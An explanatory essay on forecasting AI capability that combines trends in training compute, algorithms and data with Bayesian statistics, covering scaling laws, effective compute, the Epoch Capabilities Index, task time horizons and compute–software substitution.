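# Combining compute, algorithm and data trends into one Bayesian forecast of AI capability

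## The three drivers of AI progress and the Bayesian way of combining them

Forecasting AI capability means estimating how well AI systems will perform in the future. Most such forecasts concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, which learn by predicting text and are then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. These models have improved mainly because developers train them with more computing power, better algorithms, and more or better data. One way to forecast capability is to estimate each driver's growth rate, with its uncertainty, and then use Bayesian statistics, a method for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, to combine the estimates into a single set of probabilities for future capability.

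The trouble is that the drivers have risen together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one numerical scale of capability and found the best of them gaining about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's gain is roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Training compute, algorithms and data all grew over the same years. (Progress has not always been so even: Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.)

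Anyone who only wants next year's figure can extrapolate the past trend. But estimating how much of the yearly gain would disappear if training compute grew more slowly, whether because chips ran short or investors lost patience, requires some idea of what each driver was contributing. The record of total capability is not enough to determine that.

### Compute, algorithms and data

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. For a language model a simple rule comes close:

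C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) compares the roughly 700,000 operations used to train the Perceptron Mark I, a neural network from 1957, with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

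Algorithms are the procedures that turn compute and data into a model. The standard example, which the research organisation Epoch AI also uses, is the move from LSTMs to the Transformer. LSTMs are networks that read text one token after another, while the Transformer processes all the tokens in a passage at once and relates each one to the others. Trained with the same compute, a Transformer predicts text better than an LSTM.

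Data can improve in quantity or quality. Adding tokens increases D, and therefore compute, while improving their quality changes neither. A developer who filters spam and duplicates out of a web crawl, and trains on the same quantity of cleaner text, gets a stronger model for the same FLOP. Epoch AI therefore counts better data together with better algorithms as "software progress", which it measures by how far the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls each year. Many papers call all of this "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI admits to doing so too, though it thinks the term is probably a misnomer. Strictly, algorithmic progress includes only the gains from better algorithms.

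### A scaling law, term by term

Researchers usually measure the effect of extra compute by the change in pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a text. The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and the pretraining loss is the average over many predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, about 1.95. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, would be 7, as if it were choosing at random among seven equally likely tokens.

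Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that tracking loss is key to understanding the course of AI progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss helps to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but adds that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

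A scaling law is a fitted formula for the loss. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. Whether the next word will be "sofa" or "couch", for example, often cannot be predicted with certainty. The term A/N^α is the added loss from the model's finite size, and it shrinks as the number of parameters N grows. B/D^β is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text, D. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D increase.

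Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With the unrounded versions of those constants, one can compare Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that was four times larger but saw far less text:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
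|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Size penalty (A/N^α) | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Data penalty (B/D^β) | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 2.000 | 1.974 |

The two models used about the same compute, but Chinchilla's loss comes out 0.026 lower. No model can reduce the 1.817, and the difference is about a seventh of the rest of Gopher's loss, which training could remove. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla also beat Gopher on a large range of tests, scoring 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

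The smaller model wins because it splits its compute better between parameters and tokens. At a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens, and the best split is the point where such a swap no longer helps in either direction. Calculus puts that point where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. For Chinchilla, both quantities are 0.028. For Gopher, they are 0.018 and 0.048, so its designers would have done much better to move compute from parameters to text. The best split is about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio stays nearly constant as budgets grow because α and β are almost equal. Developers now often choose to train on far more tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they accept some waste in training to get a small model that is cheap to run.

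The formula also gives a first estimate of how much additional compute helps. If Chinchilla's compute budget were ten times larger, with the increase split evenly between parameters and tokens, the predicted loss would fall from 1.974 to 1.921, which is about a third of the removable part. Each further tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left, so returns diminish at a rate one can calculate.

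Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants were off because their fitting program averaged errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made it stop before it found the best fit. The same mistake made their error bars far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that intervals that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500. Even the corrected constants are uncertain. The estimate of B is 2085 with a standard error of 1,293, partly because a larger B with a larger exponent gives nearly the same curve over the range of the experiments. A forecast that treats B as exactly 2085 leaves out uncertainty that should be included in the final answer.

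### Effective compute

The scaling law describes one training recipe. If developers find a better architecture or clean up their data, its constants change by an amount the formula doesn't predict. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) accounts for such improvements by multiplying the parameter count N and the token count D each by a factor that rises exponentially with the calendar year, then putting these "effective" values into the law. A model from a later year is therefore treated as though it were larger and trained on more tokens than it really was. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add up to a single growth rate for efficiency.

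The result is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software since a reference date. If today's software needs a sixth of the compute that software at the reference date needed for the same performance, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 6 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

Suppose a developer had kept to Gopher's 300 billion training tokens and tried to reach Chinchilla's loss only by making the model larger. By the refitted law, the model would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. That factor, by which compute would have to rise to match the better recipe, is the recipe's compute-equivalent gain. The gain depends on the baseline. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues put it at only two to four times for the largest models of the day when the baseline is the scaling advice that the field followed before 2022, which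 did add some data as models grew.

Effective compute lets a forecaster estimate how much slower growth in training compute would reduce progress. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and software progress is threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. If training compute grows only twofold, effective compute grows sixfold. Because capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, it is natural to measure progress on a logarithmic scale, where this slowdown reduces the yearly advance by 28%. If software progress is instead tenfold, the same slowdown cuts effective compute growth from 40-fold to 20-fold and reduces the yearly advance by 19%. These figures assume that software keeps its pace when compute growth slows, which is far from certain. Even under that optimistic assumption, the effect of the slowdown depends on the rate of software progress, which nobody knows well.

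### Bayes' rule with two hypotheses

In a simple example, software progress is either 3× or 10× a year, and a forecaster considers the two equally likely. Those even odds are the prior, the forecaster's belief before seeing the data. A study then measures progress at 6× a year, with an error of a factor of 2, so one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is ln 2, or 0.693.

The likelihood is the probability of getting that measurement if a given hypothesis is true. If errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−z²/2), where z is the distance from the hypothesis to the measurement in standard deviations. The distance from 3 to 6 is ln(6/3) = 0.693, which is exactly one standard deviation. The distance from 10 to 6 is ln(10/6) = 0.511, or 0.74 standard deviations. To apply Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood,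 then divides by the sum of these products so that the probabilities add up to one. The result is the posterior, the forecaster's belief after seeing the data.

| | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Distance from 6× (z) | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Likelihood, exp(−z²/2) | 0.607 | 0.762 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.303 | 0.381 |
| Posterior | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The posterior for 10× is 0.381 / (0.303 + 0.381), about 56%. That is a small shift from 50%, and it should be. A measurement with an error of a factor of 2 can hardly tell 3 from 10 when it lands between them. (In plain subtraction 6 is closer to 3 than to 10. Growth rates multiply, though, and in ratios 6 is closer to 10.)

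The prior matters as well. A forecaster who started out 80% sure of 3× would put only 24% on 10× after reading the same study. When the evidence is this weak, two careful people who start with different priors will usually still disagree after reading it.

The set-up can also mislead if neither hypothesis is true. Suppose the measurement had been much sharper, with an error of a factor of 1.3. The same calculation now gives 10× a posterior of 83%, yet neither hypothesis fits, because the measurement is almost two standard deviations from 10× and more than two and a half from 3×. Bayes' rule divides belief only among the listed hypotheses, so if the forecaster left out the true rate, it can still give a high probability to the least bad option. Spreading the prior over every rate from, say, 1× to 100× would fix this, and the sharp measurement would then concentrate the posterior near 6×.

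The posterior predictive distribution turns beliefs about growth rates into a forecast. To compute it, the forecaster works out the forecast under each hypothesis and weights each by its posterior probability. With training compute growing fourfold, effective compute next year grows 12 times with probability 44% and 40 times with probability 56%. Averaging the growth rates before forecasting would instead give a result that the forecaster believes will not happen. The weighted average on the log scale is about 5.9× a year, or a 34-fold gain from software over two years, but the two-year gain is 9-fold under one hypothesis and 100-fold under the other. The gap between these two outcomes widens with every year of the forecast.

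### What people mean by a Bayesian forecast

The word "Bayesian" gets attached to at least three different activities, and they do not deserve the same trust.

Often it means running guesses through a simulation. The forecaster writes down a probability distribution for each input, and a computer draws a value from each, calculates the outcome, and repeats this thousands of times. For example, one input to Epoch AI's interactive model for its "direct approach" to AI timelines is the number of tokens a judge would have to read before reliably telling a model's writing from a human expert's. The default distribution for that number came from an internal poll, with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000. A simulation is a sound way to carry uncertainty from inputs to outputs, but no step in it compares the guesses with observations. In the two-hypothesis example, it would leave the odds on 3× and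 10× at fifty-fifty however many studies came out.

Conditioning a model on data, as the table above did on a tiny scale, is Bayesian in the strict sense. It requires writing down a likelihood, so anyone can see how far a given result should move the answer. The Epoch AI index of model capability works in this way, using a statistical model and benchmark results to estimate how capable each AI model is and how hard each benchmark is. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry gives better-justified uncertainty as a reason for the change.

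A forecaster can also read the evidence and adjust a judgement informally. The Epoch AI essay that defines software progress surveys the estimates and then gives a personal best guess of about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Its author admits that the figure might depend on something as arbitrary as that morning's breakfast. An experienced forecaster can account for flaws in a study that no one has managed to put into a formula. But nobody else can rerun the judgement with one study removed, or check whether it counted the same evidence twice.

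Real forecasts usually combine all of these. The forecaster sets priors by judgement, updates some of them with data, and uses a simulation to project them all forward in time. This is fine as long as readers can tell which numbers the data could have changed.

### The simpler rival

A Bayesian model that combines the three drivers has to compete with a simpler method, which is to extrapolate the trend in total capability over time. Extrapolation requires no scaling law, no view on whether software progress is 3× or 10×, and no estimate of training compute, which developers of leading models mostly no longer publish. It uses the calendar date as a proxy for every driver, including any that the forecaster has failed to think of.

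Forecasting from release date has a decent record. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six methods by fitting each to older models and predicting the benchmark scores of newer ones. The best method used release date to predict a general capability measure, then used that measure to predict the score, with a typical error of 8 percentage points. The same method with training compute in place of the date had an error of 10 or 11 points. Compute did slightly better than date at predicting scores directly, without the capability measure, and the test covered just 38 models, only some of them at the frontier. Still, a forecaster would have gained little accuracy by estimating each model's compute.

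A forecast from compute alone leaves out software, and extrapolating by date works well only while the drivers keep moving together. People worry about the case in which they stop doing so. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines the length of software task, measured by how long a person would need, that AI agents can finish half the time. On the existing trend, month-long tasks arrive in 2029. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, they arrive in 2033, a delay that extrapolating by date cannot produce. This result depends on the assumption that algorithmic progress requires compute for experiments and not research labour, so that a compute slowdown also slows software progress. The paper acknowledges that this rules out AI systems speeding up the research on their own, so readers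 who expect that will find 2033 much too late.

A straight-line forecast can also be too low. Ho and colleagues, who call their own straight-line forecast "naive", found that a line drawn through the data up to September 2024 would have come out slightly low over the following year. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Epoch AI has since measured the frontier of its capability index rising by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning. A forecast built from drivers would not automatically have done better. Reasoning was a software advance, so a forecaster who assumed that software would keep improving at its old rate would have missed it too.

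## Measuring capability on a single scale

Forecasters need a number to predict, whether they extrapolate capability over time or estimate it from trends in compute, algorithms and data. One option is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. According to Epoch AI, most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. A benchmark can also be too hard to distinguish models. GPT-2 was far more capable than the first GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Forecasters therefore have to combine many benchmarks to get a long enough record to forecast from.

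### Joining the benchmarks

Ho and colleagues join them with an equation adapted from item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

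Take a model 1 unit above a benchmark's difficulty. If the slope is 1, its predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 1/1.368, or 73%. Other gaps and slopes give these predictions:

| Capability minus difficulty | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% | 99.8% |

With a slope of 1, the first unit of capability above a test's difficulty adds 23 percentage points to the score, and the third adds 7. The same gain in capability can therefore raise scores a lot on one test and very little on another.

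The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of all possible pairings and an average of about seven benchmarks per model. The fit estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark, 255 numbers in all. It minimizes the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer benchmarks, because two benchmarks can share a scale only if enough models link them. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise in capability over time is not a built-in assumption.

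Someone still has to choose the scale's zero and unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. More scores would not help, since any dataset would fit both versions equally well. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. It is easily fixed by setting the values for one benchmark. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and o3, an OpenAI model from four months earlier, has 2.51. The gap equals about three months of progress at the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year. On WinoGrande, it would be a difference of less than one percentage point.

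The shape of the curve matters more than where the scale's zero is placed. Equal steps on the scale are equal steps in the log-odds of the predicted score, and the frontier's progress is steady only when measured in log-odds. The scale is also less reliable at the top than in the middle. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the fit overestimates how hard those benchmarks are.

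Working from benchmark averages also has a drawback. Item response theory normally uses answers to individual questions, as *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) does. On one dataset, that paper's ability estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with plain average scores, so averaging within a single test loses very little. But when tests are combined, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make the stitching model in effect count it twice, even though no answers had changed. Ho and colleagues accept this because many benchmarks have no question-level results to use.

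### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the method to continuously updated data to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The *Overview* also discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the original paper. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year equals about 13 points a year.

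An ECI value means little without the benchmark scores behind it. For example, GPT-5 mini at medium effort had an ECI of 142 and scored 78% on a mock AIME (an American school mathematics competition) and 19% on FrontierMath.

In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced its best-fit calculation with a Bayesian one. The equation is the same, but the program now returns thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, each plausible given the scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the priors. Each capability and difficulty has a uniform prior from −50 to 50 on a raw scale, which is wide enough for the scores to determine the estimates. The slopes share a distribution whose spread the program estimates from the data, so the slope estimate for a benchmark with few results also draws on results from the other benchmarks. No prior favours newer or larger models, so forecasters won't mistake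 a trend built into the priors for one in the data.

For the likelihood, Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Each benchmark has its own noise level, σ_b, and if the predicted score is μ, the standard deviation of actual scores around it is

2 × σ_b × √(μ(1 − μ))

The noise is greatest when the predicted score is 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%.

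The index reports the average of the plausible values for each model, with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the equation and priors are right, there is a 90% chance that the model's capability is within this interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. Ho and colleagues drew their error bars where moving one model's capability raised the fitting error by 5%, so their bars can't be read directly as probabilities.

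Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the revision changed scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Its benefit is in comparing models. GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Each probability is the share of the plausible sets in which Astra scores higher.

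Claude Fable 5.2 set the index's record of 174 in November 2026, up from the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. That five-point lead equals about four months of progress at 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI measured for reasoning models. Hong (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Scores change slightly when Epoch AI refits the whole dataset. For example, Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A forecaster should therefore take all the scores in a trend from the same edition of the index.

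The new likelihood uses a beta distribution, which cannot produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI records perfect scores as 99.9%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects that the results depend on this choice.

The value used to record a perfect score can change a model's estimated capability. If a model's only result is a perfect score on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, which is the slope of the puzzle test ARC-AGI, and a noise level of 0.1, the centre of Epoch AI's prior, Epoch AI would record the score as 99.9%. This fits best with a capability 21 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Recording it as 99% would give 17 points, and 99.99% would give 23. Real models have other results that also constrain the estimate, so the effect on published scores should be smaller. However, the strongest models have the most perfect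 scores, and a forecast depends most on those models. A likelihood based on the number of questions would avoid the problem, because a model that gets 98% right in the long run will often answer 30 out of 30 correctly.

### How measurement error enters the forecast

A model's published score can differ from a forecaster's trend for two reasons:

observed score = trend + scatter + measurement error

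The likelihood includes scatter because real models fall above or below any smooth line. The credible interval describes measurement error. If scatter and measurement error are independent, their variances add, and the total sets the width of the bell curve in the likelihood.

A forecaster who treats published capability scores as exact will mistake weak evidence for decisive evidence. Suppose two hypotheses start from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, one with the frontier rising 14 points a year and the other 18. For Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 ten months later, the first predicts 161.7 and the second 165.1. Epoch AI, using its earlier method, scored Fable 5 at 162.5 with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. That score favours 14 over 18 by only about 2 to 1. If the standard deviation had been about 0.7, as it was for GPT-5.1,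 the same score would have favoured 14 by about 600 to 1. If scatter adds another 2 points of standard deviation to Fable 5's actual error, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1.

The intervals differ so much partly because GPT-5.1 is right beside an anchor, while Fable 5 is well above both anchors. Saturation also contributes. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates the error in ECI by dividing a benchmark's noise by the steepness of its curve. In its simplified model, the error is about 0.75 points for a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and about 4 points for a score of 95%, where the curve is roughly five times flatter.

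The errors are also correlated across models. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of a hard benchmark, it will overrate every model that did well on it, and averaging those models will not remove the error. It is safest to run the forecast separately on each plausible set of values and pool the results, rather than give each model an independent error bar.

A credible interval doesn't cover every problem with the tests themselves. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar quality scale to track the cost of AI services, then removed benchmarks flagged for contamination, where test questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models barely changed (correlation 0.998), but the estimated price trend, a fall of 0.73 log points a year, changed by 0.49. The ranking is enough for choosing a model, but forecasters extrapolate the distances between models, which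 are much more sensitive to flaws in the benchmarks.

### Time horizon and pretraining loss

Whitfill and colleagues forecast a different measure, the task time horizon. The evaluation group METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the agents' success rate against the logarithm of task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The mathematics is close to the stitching equation, with log task length in place of difficulty, but the result is in hours and minutes.

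Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability score to log time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, meaning that the score accounted for about 85% of the variation in log horizon. The line is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

which gives GPT-5 about three hours and the GPT-4 of March 2023 a little under four minutes. Each doubling takes 0.19 units, or 4.5 ECI points, close to the 5 points that Epoch AI observed when it launched the index. Single benchmarks mostly predicted the horizon less well, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. The link is good enough for translating one measure into the other within the range of the data. It is weaker as independent confirmation, because both measures climb with release date and would correlate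 to some extent even if they had little else in common.

A time horizon is also hard to measure when the test tasks are too short. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tries to measure how long a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning, but its test set has too few long tasks. One way to get an estimate anyway is to add invented benchmarks on which the model scores 0%. A critic in the discussion objected that Astra might well succeed on most tasks of two to four hours, and preferred to say that it has no well-defined horizon of this kind. The reply conceded that the field needs longer tests. Even with better tests, a horizon measured on software tasks reveals little about a model's ability in vision or law.

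Pretraining loss has the opposite strengths. It needs no exam, it changes smoothly, and the scaling law predicts it from parameters and data, so a forecaster can connect it directly to the drivers. But it doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan pointed out. Comparisons between developers require the same test text and a correction for how each model divides text into tokens, and there was little to compare until some laboratories published loss curves in 2026. It is also hard to translate a fall in loss into abilities. For example, the scaling law predicts Chinchilla's lower loss, but not how much better it did on MMLU.

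### Is ability one number?

The ECI assumes that a model that is better at one thing is better at everything, apart from noise, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, their equation predicts too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models score higher than predicted and several Claude models score lower. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, whose analysis they cite, found that two patterns explain most of the variation in nearly the same data. The first is roughly general capability, and the second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", is strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

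They argue that one number still predicts most scores, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40. That is a fair defence for long-run trends, though it helps that the dataset runs from the first LLaMA models to GPT-5, which almost any sensible scale would separate. General capability differs much less among models released within a few months of each other, and specialisation can determine their order. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Adding a second ability to the equation would capture this, but would require estimating 217 more numbers, one for each model and one for each benchmark, from the same 1,324 scores.

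For a forecast of general progress over several years, one number is probably good enough. For a forecast mainly about coding, the software engineering version of the index or a trend on the particular benchmark would be better. High scores don't guarantee good performance at work, however. Hong gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. A forecaster who wants to predict what AI will do in an office has to estimate separately how scores translate into performance at work, and give that estimate its own uncertainty.

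## How compute and algorithms act together

After choosing a capability scale, forecasters still have to decide how compute and software progress combine to determine capability. In the earlier example, training compute grew fourfold and software progress was threefold, so effective compute, which is the product of the two, grew 12-fold. Multiplying them is an assumption about how AI works, and it could be wrong. How forecasters combine them makes little difference while both grow at their usual pace. It would matter a great deal if compute stopped growing, because software progress might then keep raising capability as much as before, or might raise it very little.

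### Multiplication

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues write the effective parameter and token counts, and the loss that follows from them, as

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. The last equation is the augmented scaling law.

Effective compute, 6 × N_eff × D_eff, is then

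C_eff = C × e^((g_N + g_D) × t)

Software is now a multiplier on compute that depends only on the date. The multiplier reaches 2 when (g_N + g_D) × t equals ln 2, so its doubling time is

T = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

The paper's central estimates imply a g_N of about 0.06 and a g_D of about 0.90. These add up to 0.96, and 0.693/0.96 is 0.72 years, a little under nine months. Only the combined rate is reasonably stable. Neither g_N nor g_D is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, and when the team refitted the equation to resampled data, a higher value for one tended to come with a lower value for the other. The separate estimates are therefore too uncertain to show that nearly all the progress came from learning more from the same text and almost none from making better use of parameters.

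To get these estimates, the team collected more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and had the necessary information for about 231. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and each has a published or newly measured perplexity on Penn Treebank or on one of two sets of Wikipedia articles. The team then compared some 90 specifications (15 forms of the equation, each with six settings for how strongly to penalise large coefficients) by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. The preferred specification has an R² of about 0.91 on the models left out. It gives each benchmark its own A and B, and it drops the irreducible loss E, which the team could not estimate reliably from the data, though including E changes the results very little.

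The estimated doubling time was 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), equivalent to software progress of 2.7× per year (1.8× to 6.4×). Pooling the ten best specifications gives 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6). The pooled interval is better for a forecast because several specifications predict almost equally well and nobody knows which is right.

The paper's best-known number is a total gain of 22,000× between 2014 and 2023, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues describe as a naive extrapolation. Small errors in a doubling time compound quickly, so over nine years the two ends of the preferred model's interval would give 190× and 17 million×. The dataset also contains no direct observation of a gain as large as 10,000×. When the team looked for later models that matched an older one with less compute, the doubling time was about 6 months for GPT-2 and about 15 months for Megatron-LM, another large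 model from 2019.

The 8-month figure is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only pretraining and its data end before the first reasoning models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists it beside two later estimates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4× a year, and researchers derived about 3× a year from the prices of open models. Both are fairly close to 2.7×, but Epoch AI's best guess of 10× is much higher.

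The form of the equation has stayed in use longer than the number because it makes forecasting easy. If software multiplies compute, a year of software progress provides the same multiplier to a university training a small model as to a leading laboratory, whether compute is growing quickly or not at all. A forecaster can then estimate the growth rates of software and compute separately and add their logarithms.

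Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried a simpler formula that predicts loss from total compute and date, without N and D. The average squared error on models left out of the fit rose from about 0.05 to 0.72. A formula that uses only compute treats a model with one parameter and 10^24 training tokens as the equal of a model with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, but extra tokens are of little use to a model too small to learn from them. Parameters and tokens are complements, and the same might be true of compute and software.

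### Substitutes and complements

Economists have a standard formula for the extent to which one input can stand in for another. It is called the constant-elasticity production function. With C for training compute and S for software efficiency, both measured relative to their levels today, it is

Y = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × S^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the combined result, and a is the weight on compute (between 0 and 1). The important parameter, ρ, sets how easily one input can replace the other.

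If ρ is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes, and Y is their weighted average. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches C^a × S^(1 − a), so the inputs multiply. With equal weights, this is the square root of effective compute, which only changes the unit on a logarithmic scale. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the formula to labour and capital, and describes a hard bottleneck in this case. With compute fixed at 1, even infinitely good software could not raise Y above a^(1/ρ), which is 2 for equal weights and a ρ of −1.

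The table uses equal weights:

| Growth from today | ρ = −1 (complements) | ρ = 0 (multiplication) | ρ = 1 (perfect substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 10×, software 10× | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Compute 3×, software 2× | 2.40 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Compute unchanged, software 100× | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |

The second row resembles an ordinary year, and the three columns differ by about 2% at each step. No measure of capability is accurate enough to detect a difference that small. The third row represents a long freeze in compute, and the highest answer is 25 times the lowest.

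An approximation shows why ordinary years reveal so little. When C and S have grown by similar amounts,

ln Y ≈ a × ln C + (1 − a) × ln S + ½ × ρ × a × (1 − a) × (ln C − ln S)²

The first two terms represent simple multiplication. ρ appears only in the last term, where it multiplies the square of the gap between the two logarithms. With compute up 3× and software up 2×, the gap is 0.41, its square is 0.16, and the last term is about 0.02 × ρ. Researchers would need models with a large gap to estimate ρ, such as a 2012 network trained with a 2026 compute budget.

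In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a law in which the effects of compute and algorithms multiply to more than a hundred image-recognition models. They found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. When a reader asked in the paper's online discussion whether compute and algorithms had behaved as complements or substitutes, Erdil replied that the model assumed multiplication and that the data could hardly test this, because they contained so few unusual combinations of the two. Erdil thought there had to be some complementarity, but that it would probably show only at extreme ratios, and so warned against using the model to predict systems with an unusual mix of inputs.

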